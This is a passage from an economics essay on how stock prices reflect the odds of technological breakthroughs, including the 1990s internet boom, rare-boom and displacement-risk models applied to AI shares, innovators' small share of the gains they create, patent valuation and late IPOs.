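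Pástor and Veronesi then checked whether so much uncertainty was plausible. That level of uncertainty implies that Nasdaq share prices should have had annual volatility of about 47%, and the actual figure was between 41% and 47%. The check is useful but cannot rule out a bubble, since excited trading would also make prices volatile. The result also depends on the assumptions. If competitors arrive after 15 years on average, investors must have expected a profit advantage of about 5 percentage points instead of 3. The prices of Amazon and Priceline were hard to justify even in this model. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the peak can be explained without assuming irrationality, not that investors were fully rational.

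### When everyone depends on the new technology

In that model, uncertainty about a new technology affects only the firms that use it, so investors don't demand a higher return for it. In their 2009 paper, Pástor and Veronesi ask what happens when the whole economy might adopt the technology.

In the model, a few small firms start using a new technology. Nobody knows how much it would add to the economy's productivity. The first estimate is zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year, and people update it by watching the small firms. After exactly eight years, the economy either converts to the new technology, at a cost of 10% of its capital, or never does. With the model's settings, it converts if the estimated gain is above roughly 4 percentage points a year. At the start, the chance of conversion is about 2%.

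Good news about the technology raises the profits that investors expect from the small firms, which pushes their share prices up, but it also makes adoption more likely, which pushes the prices down. If the economy adopts the technology, everyone's wealth depends on how well it works. The small firms then do best when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters little, and worst when the whole economy has converted to a disappointing technology. Because their risk has become economy-wide instead of firm-specific, investors pay less for the same expected profits.

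The second effect can be very large. If the estimated gain is right at the point where the economy is indifferent,

price if adopted ÷ price if not adopted = e^(−γA²σ²),

where *γ* is relative risk aversion, *σ* is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, and *A* measures how many years the gain has to build up. In the model *γ* is 4, *σ* is about 3.5% and *A* is about 18, which makes the ratio about 0.2. The small firms' expected profits are the same either way, but their shares are worth about 80% less if the economy adopts the technology.

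In the simulations, the economy is unlikely to adopt a new technology early on, and good news about it raises the share price. As adoption approaches, the technology's risk spreads to the whole economy and investors demand a higher return for bearing it, so the price falls even though the technology is succeeding. In hindsight, a successful revolution therefore looks something like a bubble. But investors never expected prices to fall, because they didn't know that the economy would adopt the technology. Averaged over all the simulations, including those without a revolution, returns matched what investors had expected.

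Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on two revolutions. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's beta, which measures how far it typically moves when the rest of the market moves by 1%, rose from 1.0 to 2.0. This is what the model predicts if the internet was becoming a risk to everyone. American railroad shares fell further than other shares before and during 1857, and their beta rose sharply in the 1850s. Pástor and Veronesi take this as a sign that the economy committed to railroads around then, as lines began to spread west of the Mississippi.

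The evidence is suggestive at best. A banking panic in 1857 could have lowered share prices for other reasons. Nobody observed when adoption happened in either case, so Pástor and Veronesi inferred the date partly from the share prices that the model is supposed to explain. The simulated fall is also too small. In the version they matched to the internet, the new firms' market value rises fivefold and then halves, whereas the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value.

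### Does the price fall survive a more realistic model?

The 2009 paper won the Stephen A. Ross Prize in 2025, and commentators have applied it to AI. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concludes from it that valuations of AI shares, such as price-earnings ratios, will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute the model's central result. They reran Pástor and Veronesi's code and found that prices fall before adoption only if the economy must make the adoption decision on a date fixed in advance. If it can instead adopt the technology whenever that is worthwhile, prices rise throughout the revolution.

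They explain the difference with an approximation:

log price ≈ log price if adopted today + (share of the remaining time before expected adoption) × γA²σ²

With the numbers above, *γA²σ²* is about 1.6, and about 21 years remain at the set date, so bringing expected adoption one year closer lowers the price by about 7%. If adoption can happen at any time, each piece of good news brings adoption only a little closer, and the higher expected profits more than make up for the extra risk. If there is only one possible date and it is near, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to adoption now, and most of the 80% loss then comes almost at once.

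Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version of their model with flexible timing and reported very similar results. But for that version they showed only the ratio of market value to book value, which rises and then falls. Gutierrez and Ready found that the ratio falls because book value grows faster than the share price. The valuations of AI firms could therefore decline, as Advisor Perspectives expects, while their share prices keep rising.

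Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of the most important settings, and none produced a price fall when the timing was flexible. They did get a price fall with settings they consider implausible, such as very short-lived changes in productivity.

Gutierrez and Ready also looked at profits, which should have kept improving while prices fell if the model were right about the internet. They followed the fifth of Nasdaq firms that were most expensive relative to sales at the end of 1996. When these shares collapsed, the firms' profits relative to book value fell sharply too, and so did analysts' forecasts. The collapse therefore looks more like a response to bad news about the firms than to fear of a technology that was succeeding. This better fits Pástor and Veronesi's earlier model, in which a share loses value when investors learn that growth will be slow.

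Gutierrez and Ready studied the companies held by five large AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025 and found that profits and share prices rose together. They argue that, since around 70% of firms were already using AI, any price fall caused by approaching adoption should have begun by then. If AI shares do crash, they think the cause is unlikely to be the one Pástor and Veronesi proposed in 2009. They admit that nobody can measure the probability that the whole economy will adopt AI, so their argument is partly a matter of judgement. Their finding also does not show that AI shares were fairly priced, since prices and profits can rise together in a boom that goes too far.

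### Do investors expect fast growth to last too long?

Both of Pástor and Veronesi's models assume that investors judge the odds correctly. Other economists think that investors extrapolate, expecting a fast-growing company to keep growing fast for longer than it will. Rafael La Porta found in the 1990s that shares with the highest long-term earnings forecasts from analysts later earned lower returns than those with the lowest.

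Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer later explained this as an exaggeration of a real pattern. Companies that have grown very fast are more likely than others to become giants, but analysts overestimate how much more likely. Suppose 1% of all companies become giants, compared with 3% of those that have grown fast. An investor who tripled this threefold difference would put a fast-growing company's chance at 9% and pay far too much for its shares. Such an investor misjudges the odds, unlike a lottery buyer who knows them.

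Analysts were very optimistic about technology in March 2000. Pástor and Veronesi report that the average forecast of long-term earnings growth was 28.8% a year for Nasdaq firms and 15.1% for firms on the two older US exchanges. At those rates, earnings would grow to 3.5 and 2.0 times their starting level in five years, but profits fell. This one episode is weak evidence that the forecasts were unreasonable, since reasonable forecasts can also turn out wrong. La Porta's result is stronger evidence because it averages over many firms and years, but most of those firms were ordinary fast growers unconnected to a technological revolution.

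If investors are only uncertain, and not extrapolating, expensive shares should earn a fair return on average, and nobody should be able to tell in advance which booms will end badly. But Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes and low returns were more likely when volatility had risen, firms were issuing many new shares, prices had accelerated, and the industry's newer companies had gained more than its older ones. They tested many traits on only 40 run-ups, which makes chance findings likely. Several traits remained significant after they corrected for this, and volatility and share issuance also predicted crashes in other countries.

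The evidence from Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's history of industries is mixed. In both the US and Britain, industries whose shares were cheap relative to dividends or book value did better than expensive ones, which tend to be newer and faster growing. But over a single year, industries that had recently done well tended to keep doing well. Before trading costs, an American who bought the previous year's best-performing industries every year from 1900 to 2014 would have ended up 870 times richer than one who bought the worst. Investors may react too slowly to good news at first and expect too much later.

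### Few revolutions, picked afterwards

In hindsight, the early share prices of successful technologies look too low, because historians of technology leave out the investors who backed the many inventions that failed. Airships, for example, once attracted interest but survived only on a small scale. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, about 98 out of 100 new technologies fail to transform the economy.

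Historians also tend to remember the booms that burst, which makes investors look more foolish than they were. Greenwood and colleagues avoid this problem by including every industry that passed their test. However, the test picks industries by their share prices, not their technology. Coal, airlines and precious metals also passed, so the results describe booms in general.

There are also far fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Four of the 40 run-ups came from the internet boom and four more from the boom that ended in 1929. The gap between the industries that crashed and those that didn't implies that returns in the two years after a run-up had a standard deviation of at least 44 percentage points. Even if the railways, the 1920s and the internet counted as three independent revolutions, the average return after their booms would have a standard error of at least 25 points. Three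 cases would therefore be too few to detect whether investors had overpaid or underpaid by a fifth.

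## Can a price differ from the odds of a breakthrough without being a mistake?

A price can differ from the odds of a breakthrough without being a mistake. As the first section showed, a fair price is below a share's expected payoff if a breakthrough would make investors richer, and above it if a breakthrough would make them poorer. Economists explain the first case with theories of rare booms and the second with theories of displacement risk. Breakthroughs are also so rare that a fair price can look wrong for decades.

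### Growth shares as a bet on booms

Growth shares are expensive relative to the book value of their firms, while value shares are cheap. Tsai and Wachter (2014), in *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multi-sector Endowment Economy*, compare the most expensive tenth of US shares by this measure with all the others between 1947 and 2010. The growth shares earned 6.6% a year more than Treasury bills and the others 8.0% more, although growth shares were more volatile and moved more with the market. Tsai and Wachter show that investors could produce this pattern without making any mistakes, though perhaps they do overpay for growth.

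In their model, total consumption grows by about 2% in an ordinary year. Each year there is, on average, a 2.86% chance of an economic disaster and an equal chance of a boom, which adds at least five percentage points to the growth rate and fades over the next couple of years. A representative investor, who consumes everything the economy produces, knows these odds and sets all prices.

The model's stock market has a value sector, whose dividends do not respond to booms, and a growth sector, which pays nothing until a boom arrives and then pays all the extra dividends the boom creates. The price of growth shares therefore depends entirely on the prospect of a boom. When a boom comes, growth shares jump. Value shares fall slightly because people who expect to be richer want to borrow, which pushes up the interest rate.

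Tsai and Wachter set the size of the booms so that growth shares would be as expensive in the model as in reality, so the high price of growth shares is not evidence for the model. As a separate check, they compared the model's booms with consumption records from 43 countries. The records contain more and larger booms than the model does, though some of those countries may be a poor guide to the United States.

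The reason for low ordinary returns takes three numbers. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a boom, *J* the percentage rise in a share's price when one arrives, and *m* the value of a dollar after a boom relative to a dollar without one. Ignoring everything else that moves the share, its return above the interest rate is approximately

average over all years ≈ p × (1 − m) × J

average over years without a boom ≈ −p × m × J.

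A boom makes the investor richer, so *m* is less than one and the first average is positive. This average is the reward for holding a share that pays off when an extra dollar is worth least to the investor. The second average must be negative, because if the share beat Treasury bills in ordinary years and also soared in a boom, buyers would bid up its price until it returned less than bills in those ordinary years. The owner of a growth share therefore earns the whole reward during the boom.

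### The peso problem

Suppose a share has a 3% chance each year of tripling in a boom, a dollar is worth 0.8 times as much after a boom as it is without one, and the interest rate is zero. If the share is fairly priced, it loses 4.9% in every year without a boom. Its expected return is 1.2% a year, which is fair compensation for its risk.

Researchers who have 30 years of data on this share will see one of the following records.

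| Booms in 30 years | Chance of this record | Average yearly return | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | −4.9% | Badly overpriced |
| 1 | 37% | +1.9% | Priced about right |
| 2 | 17% | +8.7% | Badly underpriced |
| 3 or more | 6% | +15.6% or more | Wildly underpriced |

The price is correct in every row. The first row is especially misleading because returns are steady in a record without booms, so the usual measure of statistical error would make the researchers confident in the wrong answer.

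Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s Mexico kept its exchange rate with the dollar fixed, yet traders priced pesos for future delivery below that rate. They seemed to be making the same mistake year after year until 1976, when the peso lost much of its value.

Tsai and Wachter simulated 100,000 sixty-year histories of their model economy. The table gives returns above those of Treasury bills or, in the model, short-term government bonds. The two rows for sixty-year histories report the median.

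| Record | Growth shares | Value shares |
|---|---|---|
| US data, 1947–2010 | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Model, 60 years without a boom or disaster | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Model, any 60 years | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Model, long-run average | 10.0% | 5.3% |

In Tsai and Wachter's model, growth shares earn almost twice as much as value shares in the long run, but about half as much in a quiet history with no boom. They put the chance of sixty years without a boom at about 20%, so they see no need to treat the postwar period as exceptional. This reading requires that the computer and the internet not count as booms. In one sense they don't, since US consumption growth between 1947 and 2010 had a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points a year, which makes a jump of five points unlikely. The model also overstates the gap between the two kinds of shares, because value shares beat growth shares by 2.7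 points a year in its quiet histories but by only 1.3 points in the data.

Unlimited data would not fully solve the problem. The capital asset pricing model, the standard model of risk, predicts a share's return from its beta alone. In the long-run simulation, the growth sector has a beta of 2.3 and the market earns 6.3% a year above the interest rate, so growth shares should earn about 14% above it. They earn only 10% above it, an abnormal return of −4.3% a year, even when the data contain the right number of booms. Much of their volatility comes from changes in the chance of a boom, and investors demand little extra return for bearing that risk. A researcher using the model would therefore conclude that correctly priced growth shares were overpriced.

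Bai, Hou and colleagues (2015), in *The CAPM Strikes Back?*, apply the same sampling argument to disasters. In their model, value shares lose the most in a disaster and earn higher returns to make up for it. The capital asset pricing model fails to explain these high returns in samples without a disaster but does better in samples with one. If this is right, growth shares might earn less simply because they are safer in a depression, and we could learn nothing about breakthroughs from their returns. Tsai and Wachter object that such value shares would also have had high betas in ordinary times, which they did not.

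In the model, a forecaster can use the low returns on growth shares to infer how likely investors think a boom is, but not how large they expect it to be. In histories without a boom, a higher chance of one widens the gap in returns between value and growth shares, but larger potential booms leave it nearly unchanged. They make investors willing to accept a lower return while waiting, but they also make growth shares riskier, and the two effects roughly cancel.

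Data without a boom could also make lottery stocks look overpriced, since in Tsai and Wachter's model highly skewed shares do badly whenever no boom arrives. But this is unlikely to explain most of the evidence. With a 3% yearly chance of a boom and a dollar in a boom valued at 80 cents, a shortfall of 1% a month would be fair only if lottery stocks as a group rose sixfold in a boom. Individual small firms also hit jackpots often enough that several decades of data contain plenty of them. The model also doesn't explain why lottery stocks do badly mainly when their owners have lost money on them. The explanation is more plausible for shares whose payoffs all depend on one economy-wide technology.

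In the late 1990s, the chance of a boom seemed to be rising. From 1995 to 2000, the fifth of shares that were most expensive relative to book value returned 16.2% a year more than Treasury bills, compared with 13.0% for the cheapest fifth, and were much more sensitive to the market. Rational investors raising their estimate of a boom's probability would produce this pattern, but so would investors becoming too optimistic. Tsai and Wachter concede that their kind of model may be unable to explain the "bubble" of those years.

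### When the gains go to newcomers

The investor in the rare-boom model consumes everything the economy produces, so a boom cannot leave that investor worse off. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) instead models an economy of overlapping generations, in which innovation can hurt people who are already working and investing. Competition from new firms reduces existing firms' profits, and new methods make older workers' skills less valuable. The gains go largely to the new firms' founders. Many of them have not yet entered the economy, so today's investors cannot buy stakes in their firms or agree in advance to share the proceeds.

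Suppose an invention raises total consumption by 10%, but newcomers take a fifth of the new total. Existing households then consume 1.10 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as much as before. With a relative risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth 1 / 0.88⁴, or about 1.7 times as much to them as before. Using total consumption instead would give 1 / 1.10⁴, or about 0.7, and wrongly imply that an extra dollar is worth less to them after the invention.

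Established firms with good growth opportunities can use some of the new inventions themselves, so their shares hold up better than those of firms tied to older products. These growth shares partly insure households against displacement, so households pay more for them and accept a lower average return. Value firms lose profits when their shareholders lose income, so their shares have to offer a higher return.

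Gârleanu and colleagues used differences in consumption between generations of households to estimate the size of the risk, and found support for the model. One strength of this method is that the estimates don't come from the share prices that the theory is meant to explain.

Both theories can produce low returns on growth shares in a record without a breakthrough. If the theory of rare booms is right, growth shares will earn more than value shares once the record includes enough booms, whereas under displacement risk they will earn less even then, because investors accept lower returns in exchange for protection.

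### An AI breakthrough that the household cannot insure against

Chen applies displacement risk to AI. In this model, an AI jump raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The household cannot buy the private AI capital whose owners gain from the jump. The chance of a jump is small and the same every year. Without a jump, total consumption grows by 2% a year.

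The household can buy two kinds of listed shares, AI shares and all others. AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at the start and 32% after one jump. That jump also raises total dividends by half, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other dividends rise by only 20%. Jumps can happen more than once, and some cause human extinction, which makes all shares worthless. The price-dividend ratios below come from solving the model exactly.

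| Yearly chance of a jump | Chance that a jump causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio ÷ other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

With no chance of a jump, both kinds of share would have a ratio of about 9.5. A 1% yearly chance nearly triples the ratio for AI shares and raises it by 40% for other shares, because their dividends rise a little when the household is poorer. Extinction risk, which should also affect interest rates, narrows the gap by removing some of the futures in which the insurance pays.

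The model's simple formula for these ratios is misleading at these settings. With a 1% chance of a jump and no extinction, it gives a ratio of about 76 for AI shares, nearly six times the ratio for other shares, instead of 26.5. The formula assumes that AI dividends will more than triple in every later jump, as they did in the first. But AI shares pay 32% of dividends after one jump, so they have less room to grow, and the second jump only about doubles their dividends.

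Investors pay for the insurance that AI shares provide by accepting a lower average return. At a 1% chance of a jump and no extinction, the model's equations imply that AI shares return about 7.3% a year on average and other shares 9.9%, including years with jumps. In years without a jump, AI shares return 5.8% and other shares 9.7%.

Chen compares the results with the Nasdaq Composite, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but cautions that the index covers much more than AI and that faster earnings growth explains some of the difference. The model's valuation levels are also unrealistic. Tsai and Wachter report that the price-dividend ratio of the US market averaged about 32 between 1947 and 2010, more than three times the model's ratio without a jump. The household in the model dislikes uneven consumption so much that even 2% growth implies an interest rate of almost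 13%. Only the comparison between AI shares and other shares is useful, and it depends on the assumed jump.

More extreme assumptions can justify almost any price. If a jump multiplied total consumption by ten and left the household with a twentieth of its former share, the household's consumption would halve. Even if the yearly chance of such a jump were only 0.5%, the household would value AI shares so highly as insurance that no finite price would be high enough. The model therefore shows only that displacement could explain high valuations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter infer the size of an AI boom from companies' investment instead of assuming it.

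Another reason for caution is that AI agents wrote most of the paper under Chen's direction. His preface lists the errors he knows about: a result about when households would block AI development is wrong as stated, the mathematics treats consumption after extinction loosely, and the agents left out relevant literature. These errors don't affect the valuations in the table, which follow directly from the model's pricing equation.

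### Which way the price misleads a forecaster

The two theories imply opposite corrections to a market-implied probability. Let *π* be the chance of a breakthrough that investors believe in, *q* the market-implied chance, and *m* the value of a dollar after a breakthrough relative to a dollar without one. Then

q / (1 − q) = m × π / (1 − π).

The table shows the market-implied chance when investors believe that the true chance is 1%.

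| Change in investors' consumption after a breakthrough | Market-implied chance, risk aversion 2 | Market-implied chance, risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|
| +50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| +20% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| No change | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| −25% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| −50% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

The market-implied chance of a breakthrough is lower than investors believe if the breakthrough would make them richer, and higher if it would displace them. The gap can be much larger in the second case, because the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution but cannot fall below zero as they get richer.

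The same price can therefore fit very different beliefs. If it implies a 1% chance of a breakthrough and investors' risk aversion is 4, they might believe the true chance is 4.9% if the breakthrough would raise their consumption by half, or 0.3% if it would cut their consumption by a quarter.

Investors may well be unsure which kind of breakthrough to expect. Suppose they think a breakthrough has a 70% chance of raising their consumption by half and a 30% chance of cutting it by a quarter. A dollar would be worth less to them in the first case and more in the second, and these effects almost cancel. On average, a dollar after a breakthrough is worth about 1.09 times as much to them as a dollar without one, so if they believe a breakthrough has a 1% chance, the market-implied chance is 1.1%. A price can therefore be close to the believed odds even when investors expect a breakthrough to change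 their lives enormously.

Whether a price overstates or understates the odds of a breakthrough also depends on who sets it. Chen assumes that the typical household does, and that it relies heavily on labour income. Wealthy investors who live mainly on capital and can buy into private AI companies through venture funds might gain from the same breakthrough. AI shares would then pay off when these investors are already richer, so if their trades set the price, it understates the odds they believe in.

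### Evidence that could separate these theories from mispricing

Average returns are weak evidence about rare events. In the middle 90% of Tsai and Wachter's simulated sixty-year histories, the gap between the average annual returns of value and growth shares ranged from 3.5 points in favour of value to 19.6 points in favour of growth, which is wide enough to fit almost any historical record.

Recent returns on AI-exposed shares are hard to interpret. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured growth in AI use with data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to more than 400 language models. They combined weekly growth in usage, spending and active users into one index, then sorted companies into fifths by their estimated exposure, meaning how strongly their shares moved with the index. From January 2024 to April 2026, the most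 exposed fifth beat the least exposed by 0.60% a week, or 0.53% after adjusting for standard risks.

If these shares were insurance against displacement, they should have earned less than other shares. Borri and colleagues note that their result has the opposite sign to earlier estimates for technology shocks. But 0.60% a week is about 31% a year, far more than the reward for risk in any of the models above. More likely, investors raised their estimates of what AI would do for these companies as news came in. Good news raises a share's return whatever the reason for its original price, so the result does not rule out the insurance explanation.

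Borri and colleagues consider both interpretations. The most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the five days around major model releases, which suggests that investors were revising their expectations. Excluding release weeks, the gap was still 0.34% a week, so releases alone do not explain it. But investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, contracts and their own use of the products. The sample covers little more than two years, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global usage, where developers are probably overrepresented.

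Forecasts would be more informative than returns if researchers asked investors what profits they expect without a breakthrough and, separately, how likely they think a breakthrough is. An average profit forecast includes the small chance of a boom, so it will look too optimistic in a period without one even if it was reasonable. Ordinary years would soon show whether the no-breakthrough forecast was biased. Fair pricing of rare events would not explain why ordinary earnings reports consistently surprised investors. Hirshleifer and colleagues' finding that original firms had unusually high returns around such reports therefore points to neglect rather than to either theory.

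Conrad and colleagues found that shares with a high chance of a jackpot did worse when they were hard to sell short. Neither theory predicts this pattern, so if expensive AI shares showed it, mispricing would be the better explanation.

Chen's premium for displacement risk exists because households cannot buy private AI capital, and it would mostly disappear if they could. So when a large private AI company decides to go public, the price of AI shares already on the market should fall. This would be an imperfect test, because a listing also gives investors a new place to put their money and reveals information about the industry's profits.

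News about redistribution would be a sharper test of whether investors buy AI shares as insurance. Suppose the government promised to tax AI owners' consumption at 10% after a jump and give the proceeds to households, with 5% of the money wasted. Households would then lose 12% of their consumption in a jump instead of 25%, so they would need less insurance. At a 1% chance of a jump with no extinction, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares would fall from 2.0 to about 1.4 times that of other shares. The tax would not affect company profits, so if AI shares fell as such a policy became more likely, that would be hard to explain unless investors had been buying them as insurance.

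## How much of a breakthrough's value reaches shareholders?

Rare booms and displacement risk change how much investors value a dollar received after a breakthrough. A share can also have a low price because the company keeps little of the value it creates, as the first section showed. According to the best-known estimate, US innovators have kept on average about 2% of the gains they create. Some firms have kept much more, so the average is a poor guide to any single firm.

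### Why a useful invention can earn little

Suppose a firm finds a way to do for $20 a job that used to cost $100, saving $80 each time. While a patent protects the method, the firm can charge $90, keeping $70 of the saving and leaving $10 to the customer. Once the patent expires, rivals can do the job for $25. The firm has to match that price, so it keeps $5 and the customer $75.

If the protection lasts three years and the firm goes on selling for another 17, serving a customer who needs the job once a year saves society $1,600 over the 20 years. The firm keeps 3 × $70 + 17 × $5 = $295, or 18% of the saving. The 21% US federal tax on company profits reduces this to about 15%. The saving lasts as long as people use the method, but the firm's high profits end with the protection. Many people who would not pay $90 will pay $25, and they benefit mostly after those high profits have ended.

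### The 2% estimate

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concludes that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gains from technological progress. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold could not expect to sell it at today's price, because plentiful gold would be cheap. The paper's 2004 version, summarised in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, put the fraction at about 2.2% for the US economy between 1948 and 2001.

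Nordhaus inferred innovators' share of the gains from how prices respond to lower costs. If innovators kept most of the savings, prices would fall by much less than costs, and profits would rise whenever productivity grew quickly. In data for US nonfarm businesses, most of the savings went into lower prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and judged that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

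A simplified version of the calculation shows how these two numbers produce the third. Let *a* be the owners' initial share of a gain that lasts forever, *λ* the rate at which their share shrinks, and *r* the discount rate. A permanent gain of one dollar a year is worth 1/r today, while the owners' shrinking slice of it is worth a/(r + λ). Therefore

capture = a × r / (r + λ).

With a discount rate of 9%, this is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%. At 5% it would be 1.4%.

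The 2% figure covers all productivity growth, including gains that no firm owns, such as better management or discoveries made at universities. A firm with a protected breakthrough should therefore keep more than 2% of what that breakthrough adds. Economy-wide profits also net out transfers between firms. If an innovator earns an extra $10 billion and its rivals lose $8 billion, total profits rise by only $2 billion, but the innovator's shareholders are $10 billion better off.

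The data also end in 2001, before today's largest technology companies earned most of their profits. An objection in the other direction is that productivity statistics miss many benefits, such as free online services, so the total gain may be larger than Nordhaus measured and the owners' share smaller.

Shares can become too expensive when investors overestimate how much of the gains from an innovation the innovators will keep. This mistake may have caused part of the internet bubble, according to an NBER paper.

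### What the stock market pays for a patent

*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) estimates what individual inventions are worth to their owners, using 1.8 million patents that listed US firms received between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, so the paper measures each firm's return, minus the market's, from the Tuesday of issue to that Thursday.

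Kogan and colleagues compared the volatility of shares with and without a patent grant and estimated that patents account for only about 1.45% of the variance in three-day returns around a grant. Their formula therefore treats most of any price move as noise. It also assumes that no patent is worth less than zero. If the noise in a firm's three-day returns has a standard deviation of 4%, the formula values a patent at 0.44% of the firm's value when the shares rise by 10%, 0.38% when they do not move, and 0.34% when they fall by 10%.

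Kogan and colleagues multiply this percentage by the firm's market value and divide by the number of patents it received that day. Because investors expect about 56% of applications to succeed, the price moves by 44% of a patent's value on the day of the grant, so they divide the result by 0.44. The median estimate is $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, the mean is $10.4 million, and the top 1% of patents are valued at more than $121 million. They concede that the average looks a bit high. In a European survey, inventors valued about 68% of their patents at less than €1 million.

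The measure captures private value, which can differ greatly from technical importance. In 2001, IBM patented a system for reserving an aircraft toilet. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top 20% of that year's patents by citations, but IBM's shares dipped slightly when the patent was granted, and the company later let it lapse. Amazon's patent on recommending products from the contents of a shopping cart was issued the same year, and Amazon's shares rose 34% in two days. Over the whole sample, one more citation is associated with a 0.1% to 3.2% higher value.

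*Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method gets the average right but undervalues the most valuable patents, which matter most here, and overvalues the least valuable ones. Shares in the biotechnology firm Genex beat the market by 67% in the three days after it received a patent on engineered proteins in 1990. Even if the noise in its returns had a standard deviation of 10%, the method would attribute only 1.4% of the firm's value to the patent, before the adjustment for expected success.

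### Do the best inventions make the most money?

In *When creation and capture diverge* (*Strategic Management Journal*), Giacomo Marchesini of Copenhagen Business School and Giovanni Valentini of IESE Business School compared patents' technical quality, measured by later citations, with their economic value, measured by the firm's abnormal return when it received the patent. The correlation between the two disappears among the most exceptional inventions, contrary to the conventional wisdom that they move together. IESE Insight's *Many of the patents companies file are useless* reports that only 9% of technological breakthroughs are also economic ones.

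Part of this is arithmetic, because any correlation weakens when researchers look only at the extreme cases. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.4, the correlation falls to about 0.13 among the top 1% on one measure. About 9% of that group is also in the top 1% on the other, compared with 1% by chance. An overlap of 9% may therefore mean that technical quality helps moderately at every level. IESE Insight goes further than the journal's abstract and says that the relationship turns negative at the extreme, which arithmetic alone would not produce.

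The study's explanation is that the firms best at inventing are often not the ones best placed to sell. Apple, Garmin and Abbott all cited a patent on wearable health monitors that Healthetech, a small company, filed in 2000. Healthetech lacked the factories and partners to exploit the idea and eventually let the patent lapse. Coca-Cola's 2002 patent for carbonating drinks on demand received only four citations in a decade, but ranked in the top 1% of its class for economic value because the company already had the brand and distribution. Even firms that own such assets usually face strong competitors, which limits how much of the value they can keep.

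Investors might instead have failed to recognise the best inventions. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Value of Patents Where it Matters Most* (Marchesini and Valentini, 2022), found evidence against this. Lyu and Xu's results, described earlier, do suggest that investors underprice novel patents, but a drift of around 1% is far too small to explain a case like Healthetech.

### Where the rest of the value goes

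Customers receive most of a breakthrough's value through lower prices and better products. Imitators take some, as the makers of wearable devices did. Suppliers of whatever the new technology needs also take a share. AI developers, for example, have to pay for computing whether or not their products make a profit. PitchBook (2026) forecast that SpaceX, which rents out computing power as well as launching rockets, would earn $16.3 billion from AI infrastructure in 2026, helped by agreements with Anthropic and Google.

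Workers with scarce skills can bargain for higher pay or a stake in the firm, and governments tax both the wages and the profits. Some of the gains also go to firms that did not exist when investors first got excited, which is the displacement described in the previous section. Investors at the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, for example, could not have bought Facebook, which was founded in 2004.

Some shareholders also gain at the expense of others. Kogan and colleagues found that when a firm's innovation rose by one standard deviation, it grew by an extra 2.5% to 4.6% over five years. When its competitors' innovation rose by the same amount and its own did not, it grew by 2.7% to 5.1% less. An investor who owns the whole market holds both kinds of firm, so a broad share index may barely move even when one company in it gains a lot of value.

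### Gains made before the public can buy

Even the value that owners capture may not reach people who buy shares on the stock market. Technology companies now list later and at much higher valuations than they used to (medians in Ritter 2026, *Initial Public Offerings*).

| Year | Age at listing | Market value after first day | Companies with a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 6 years | $65 million | 77% |
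| 1999 | 4 years | $493 million | 14% |
| 2015 | 11 years | $815 million | 26% |
| 2025 | 12 years | $3,027 million | 24% |

When a firm grows to $1 trillion, its first public shareholders can multiply their money by about 15,000 if it listed at $65 million, but by at most about 330 if it listed at $3 billion. These values are not adjusted for inflation, but US consumer prices rose only about 2.6-fold between 1989 and 2025.

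Several studies find large gains while companies are still private. NBER's *What Accounts for the Proliferation of Billion Dollar Startups?* (2023) describes research showing that when US unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) went public, their listing price averaged 3.7 times what investors had paid when the company first reached $1 billion. Brown and Wiles (2020) studied 107 companies that stopped being unicorns between 2015 and 2020, mostly by listing or being bought. Founders and early investors made almost six times their money on average, and did much better than those who held the same companies' shares after listing. Forge Global's *Late-stage private companies* puts the median gain between reaching $1 billion and listing at 65.7% a year for 2019–2025, though Forge earns its money by trading private shares.

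These figures overstate what a private investor could expect. Only 137 of the 639 companies in the unicorn study had gone public, and companies tend to list when they have done well. Another 427 were still private, and the sample ended at the peak of a bull market. The median gain was also more modest, at 1.6 times the S&P 500's return over the same period.

The older pattern also persists. Julius Baer, a Swiss bank, points out that much of the dollar value created by Microsoft and Amazon came after they listed. The recent run of high returns on very large firms has continued too, and Bessembinder gives SpaceX's first few days as a listed company as an example in *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026). Late listing means that the public gets a smaller part of the right tail, and that stock market records leave out the stage at which the largest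 percentage gains occur. It does not make a share a bad purchase, since a price can be fair at any company size.

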